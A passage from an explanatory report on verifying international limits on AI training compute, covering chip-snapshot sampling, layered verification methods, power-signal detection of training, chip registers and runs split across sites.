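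*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the auditor's task into four parts: confirming that the declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that the known data centres did no other large jobs, and that there are no hidden data centres. A trainer who wants to cheat will choose whichever part carries the lowest risk of detection, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest part. The paper covers only work that takes thousands of chips for several months, so the 800-chip gap in the example would be too small to count.

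### Catching a run by its weights

Shavit proposed a way to do this accounting without watching every chip all the time. It works because any chip used in training has to hold some of the model's weights in memory.

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, the chip's firmware pauses the work and copies the weights in its memory. It hashes the copy and stores the hash where the trainer can't alter it. The trainer keeps the copy itself.
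2. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering.
3. For every hash, the trainer has to supply the transcript of the run that produced those weights. The auditor checks the transcript by replaying parts of it.
4. Governments track chips from the factory to each buyer, so that the register is complete.

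Even a fragment of a model contains millions of numbers, and Shavit thinks it plausible that a trainer would find it very hard to devise a second, legitimate training run that produces exactly the same numbers. The weights have to be copied at random times, because a trainer who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy.

The inspections are physical because a trainer with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its security features. Shavit argues that most such attacks leave damage an inspector would notice. A trainer who tampers with every chip in a secret run therefore gains little, since inspectors only have to find one of those chips.

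#### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a share q of the owner's chips took part in the secret run, and each of those has a probability w of holding a snapshot from it. Each inspected chip then exposes the run with probability qw. For a probability p of catching the run at least once, the number of inspections is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − qw).

Shavit considers a training run of about 10^25 FLOP, which would occupy 314 H100 chips running at full speed for a year. If the owner has 100,000 chips, the run uses 0.314% of them (q). If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of taking at least one in a 30-day inspection period. The formula then gives about 771 inspections a year for a 90% chance of detecting the run.

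| Size of the secret run | Owner has 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | Too few chips | 60 | 6,020 |

The table gives the number of inspections per year needed for a 90% chance of detection. Large runs are much easier to find because they occupy more chips. For the 8% gap, if the secret run had 800 of the 10,000 chips to itself, inspecting 30 chips that month would give the same 90% chance. If the trainer instead used a little of every chip's time, ten inspections would be enough, because each chip would hold about three snapshots, each with an 8% chance of coming from the secret run.

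Shavit guarantees detection at these figures only for runs of at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove that the trainer went on to reach the threshold. To catch runs of 10^25 FLOP, a government would have to set the scheme's threshold at half that.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. If the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, finding a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. That would require 232 inspectors if each could inspect 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but the figure may now be too low, since Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data centre GPUs in 2023 alone.

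#### What stays secret, and what stays unsolved

The inspector takes away only hashes, and the auditor also receives the transcripts as hashes. The trainer reveals the transcripts' contents only inside a cluster that both sides trust. A trainer that doesn't want inspectors in its building can remove the disks from the selected servers and send the servers to a neutral site.

The firmware needs the weights' location in memory, which varies between programs. It also has to distinguish training from other work the same chips can run, such as climate models. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to do this. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt, and the scheme could rule out forbidden runs only on the rest. Exempting 8% of the company's chips would reopen the gap that the accounting was meant to close.

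The trainer would also need a transcript for every run that used an inspected chip, including small experiments, because an inspector can't tell from a fragment of weights how large the run was. And the scheme inherits the unsolved weaknesses of replay.

### Six ways of checking the same thing

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" so that verification does not depend on any single method. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself if fully developed.

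| Layer | How it would expose undeclared work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chips sign records of everything they run | Some versions are common, but probably not secure enough; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy traffic between chips for comparison with the declared work | Suitable taps and methods of analysis still to be developed |
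| Analog sensors | Readings such as power use don't fit the declared work | Could be added to existing data centres, but with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Ready to use; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Employees contradict one another or the declaration | Simple, with precedents; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Agencies find evidence through spies or intercepted messages | Already in use elsewhere; hard for other countries to verify |

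Baker and colleagues give no dates or probabilities for any of this. They drew on published work and 18 expert interviews, and RAND released the result as a working paper before formal peer review. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is similarly hopeful, concluding that existing hardware would be enough to verify some agreements, while others would need major investment.

The layers that rely on staff are the most ready because large runs involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A company hiding a violation would have to trust everyone who knew of it. But it could limit that knowledge to a small, carefully chosen group, and the group would be even smaller if AI systems did more of the engineering.

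#### Network taps

A network tap copies some of the data passing between racks, servers or individual chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' recording device does something similar to support proofs about a declared run. In compute accounting, auditors would use the tap to show that the chips exchanged only data belonging to declared jobs. A secret run on several servers would produce gradient traffic that doesn't match any declared job.

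A tap between servers misses traffic that stays inside a single server. This gap is limited, because a server with eight chips running at the usual rate would take a year to reach 10^23 FLOP and a century to reach 10^25. Recording the traffic between individual chips would be much harder, because the links are proprietary or built into the same package as the chip, and manufacturers would have to redesign them.

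If the cluster encrypts its traffic, as confidential computing requires, the tap records only scrambled data. The trainer would have to share the keys with the computer that analyses the recordings, which weakens the protection encryption provides. Even with the keys, nobody has a complete method for showing that a cluster's traffic came only from the declared work.

Baker and colleagues estimate that close accounting might need one tap or sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. Each side would also worry that the devices contain something extra. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs that both sides can scan and take apart, with strict limits on what the devices can transmit.

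### The rhythm in the power supply

A power meter is much simpler than a network tap. It can sit on the cable that feeds a building or a rack, the auditor can own and seal it, and its readings don't rely on the chips' own reports of their work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether such a meter could reveal training in a facility whose operator claims only to run finished models.

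Power use during training rises and falls in a regular cycle. The chips use about 30% less power while exchanging gradients than while computing them. In the published measurements behind the study, this cycle repeats about once a second. Serving users produces no such regular cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

The beat isn't perfectly steady. One slow chip delays all the others, and overheating or a congested network can change the pace for hours. A detector that looks for a single fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a frequency as it drifts. The detector cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and measures how strong each frequency is in each piece. It then searches for the path through the pieces with the highest score

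V = (1/N) [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ].

Here N is the number of pieces and k_j is the frequency chosen in piece j, counted in steps of 0.0625 cycles per second. L is the natural logarithm of the power at that frequency divided by the median for the piece. Each step up or down from one piece to the next subtracts λ = 1 from the sum. A beat seven times as strong as the median adds about 2, so a path that follows the beat still raises the sum if the beat moves one step. Random noise rarely produces such a path. In one example, a facility that was not running any training scored 0.73, below the alarm level of about 0.91.

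#### What the simulations found

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a facility in which one large job took 90% of the AI workload's peak power, with eight small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background. In the honest case, the large job served users. When it was training instead and the operator did not try to hide it, the detector found at least 96% of runs, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs when the frequency was perfectly steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

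The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to about a third when the meter took only one reading a second or averaged over a full second.

An alarm from a single five-minute window is weak evidence of undeclared compute. A day has 288 such windows, so a facility that declared all its compute would still set off about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues also combined the windows into a whole-day test, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

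They then assumed that the operator knew exactly how the detector worked and tried to make the rhythm irregular. Most attempts failed. The most successful hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the day-long test still caught 87% of those runs. For 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence didn't build up over time, so even longer observation would probably never have caught them.

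Disturbing the rhythm also made the training less efficient. In an experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, the operator needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. The method that hid best needed 93% more, which fell to 81% after the team tuned the settings for both sides. With a 93% overhead, the 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP in the accounting gap would achieve as much as 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP of ordinary training at most. It isn't clear that the penalty would be as large for a frontier model, because Kimpson and colleagues tested only one small model and their formula predicts a smaller penalty when gradients are noisier.

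#### What the simulations leave open

Nobody has yet tested this detector on the power supply of a real data centre full of training chips. Kimpson and colleagues based their simulation of training on published measurements, but they had to construct their simulation of serving users themselves and haven't compared it with real recordings. The false-positive rate therefore depends on how closely real services resemble their model. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study had given false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. Figures are now available, but they come only from simulations.

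Real facilities also have other sources of periodic signals. Kimpson and colleagues mention large batches of offline requests, scientific programs with a regular cycle, and the chips' own power controls. On a single A100, those controls produced a periodic signal within the range the detector searches. An auditor could list such sources for each building, but would need access to the hardware to do so.

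Some large runs may have steps too slow for the detector as tested, which searches for beats between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. In the Llama example, a step takes about six seconds, so the beat is about 0.17 cycles per second. The auditor could extend the search to lower frequencies by analysing longer pieces, but Kimpson and colleagues didn't test this.

In tests with smaller shares of the load, the detector still found every run when training took only 20% of the power, but the share in the accounting example is smaller still, at 8%. Equipment that smooths a building's power use could also erase the beat. Data centres may install it to help the electricity grid, so its presence wouldn't prove bad intent. The auditor would have to place the meter between that equipment and the chips.

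The method's biggest limitation for auditing a frontier developer is that such a company trains models openly, so detecting training in its data centre gives the auditor no new information. The auditor would have to work out whether a beat belongs to the declared run or to another one, and how large that other run is. Total energy use doesn't settle this because, according to Kimpson and colleagues, it only weakly limits the amount of computation when the operator is hostile. The method is better suited to a data centre whose operator has promised not to train models there at all.

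### What each signal gives away

An auditor would learn the most about what the chips did from recordings of network traffic, but these may contain the model's code and training data. An honest trainer could accept this recording only if a computer that both sides had vetted read the data and released nothing but a verdict.

A power meter is far less intrusive. It records no data or weights, but it reveals how long each training step takes and when a run starts, stops or crashes, which a competitor might find useful. The readings are also ambiguous, so a suspicious pattern would usually lead to a request for more intrusive evidence. Sensors closer to the chip are more precise. Kimpson and colleagues cite a study in which a probe on a GPU's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, but the probe requires access to the inside of the server.

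Hashed snapshots reveal almost nothing until the trainer has to explain them, and that explanation goes only to the trusted cluster. In interviews, employees can disclose anything they know, including trade secrets unrelated to the rules, so Baker and colleagues would limit the interviews to narrow questions agreed in advance.

All of these methods need a list of data centres and chips. Governments might fear that an enemy could use the list to choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless told each other where their nuclear bases were.

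### Chips that nobody registered

Sampling works only on chips the auditor knows about. Shavit suggests starting at the factories, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Inspectors would count the chips there and track them through packaging and sale. If any disappeared, the last registered holder would be responsible.

Once the register exists, the auditor can pick chips from it at random and ask their owners to produce them. If a company has secretly moved 800 of its 100,000 chips elsewhere, a random sample of 300 has a 91% chance of including at least one that the company can't produce.

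The register would have to be very accurate, though. About 800 modern chips, or 0.02% of the four million that NVIDIA shipped in 2023, can perform 10^25 FLOP in a year. Ordinary losses and clerical errors could easily affect more chips than that. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would be much easier to police, since reaching it in a year would take about 80,000 chips.

Chips sold before the register began are even harder to find. Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them all. The system can't reliably detect training runs small enough to use only the missing chips. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could trace many of the chips later.

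Governments can also look for the data centres themselves. Large ones show up in satellite and infrared images, and they need specialised equipment from suppliers who keep records. Somebody could build one underground or disguise it as another kind of facility, but more builders and suppliers would then know about it.

A more drastic approach is to make unregistered chips useless. Each chip could require a licence that expires after a few months, so a hidden cluster would slow down or stop when its licences ran out. Petrie and colleagues' guarantee processors could enforce this rule. But whoever issues the licences could also shut down a rival's data centres, so some proposals require several parties to approve a shutdown. The rule also would not affect chips that people already own.

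### Training spread over several sites

A trainer could divide a secret run among several data centres, or several companies could each contribute a few chips. Shavit's snapshots still work if the chips at every site are in the scheme. The auditor has to sample all the owners' chips as one pool, because the run may be only a tiny part of each owner's stock. That takes more inspections and is probably feasible only for the largest runs.

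Other signals get weaker when a run is spread over several sites. Each power meter records only its own site's share. If all the sites work in step, their power use should rise and fall together, and an auditor could compare the meters, though Kimpson and colleagues tested only one facility. Some methods of distributed training let the sites work alone for long periods and combine their results only occasionally, so a tap has less traffic between them to record. Ansari notes that software for recognising training from cloud companies' data also becomes less accurate when a run is spread over several providers. Each provider has records of only part of the run, so somebody would have to combine them.

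A trainer could also run one small secret job in a declared data centre and another in a hidden one, each just below the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each kind of check at half the overall limit, so that two permitted amounts can't add up to a violation. This makes every check require more work, because the auditor has to find smaller runs.

If developers learned to train powerful models on thousands of ordinary gaming computers, a register of data centre chips would miss those computers. Shavit expected such training to be slow and costly, because consumer chips exchange data much more slowly than data centre chips. If it happened anyway, Baker and colleagues would rely on human sources, since a network of that size would involve a lot of people who could report it.
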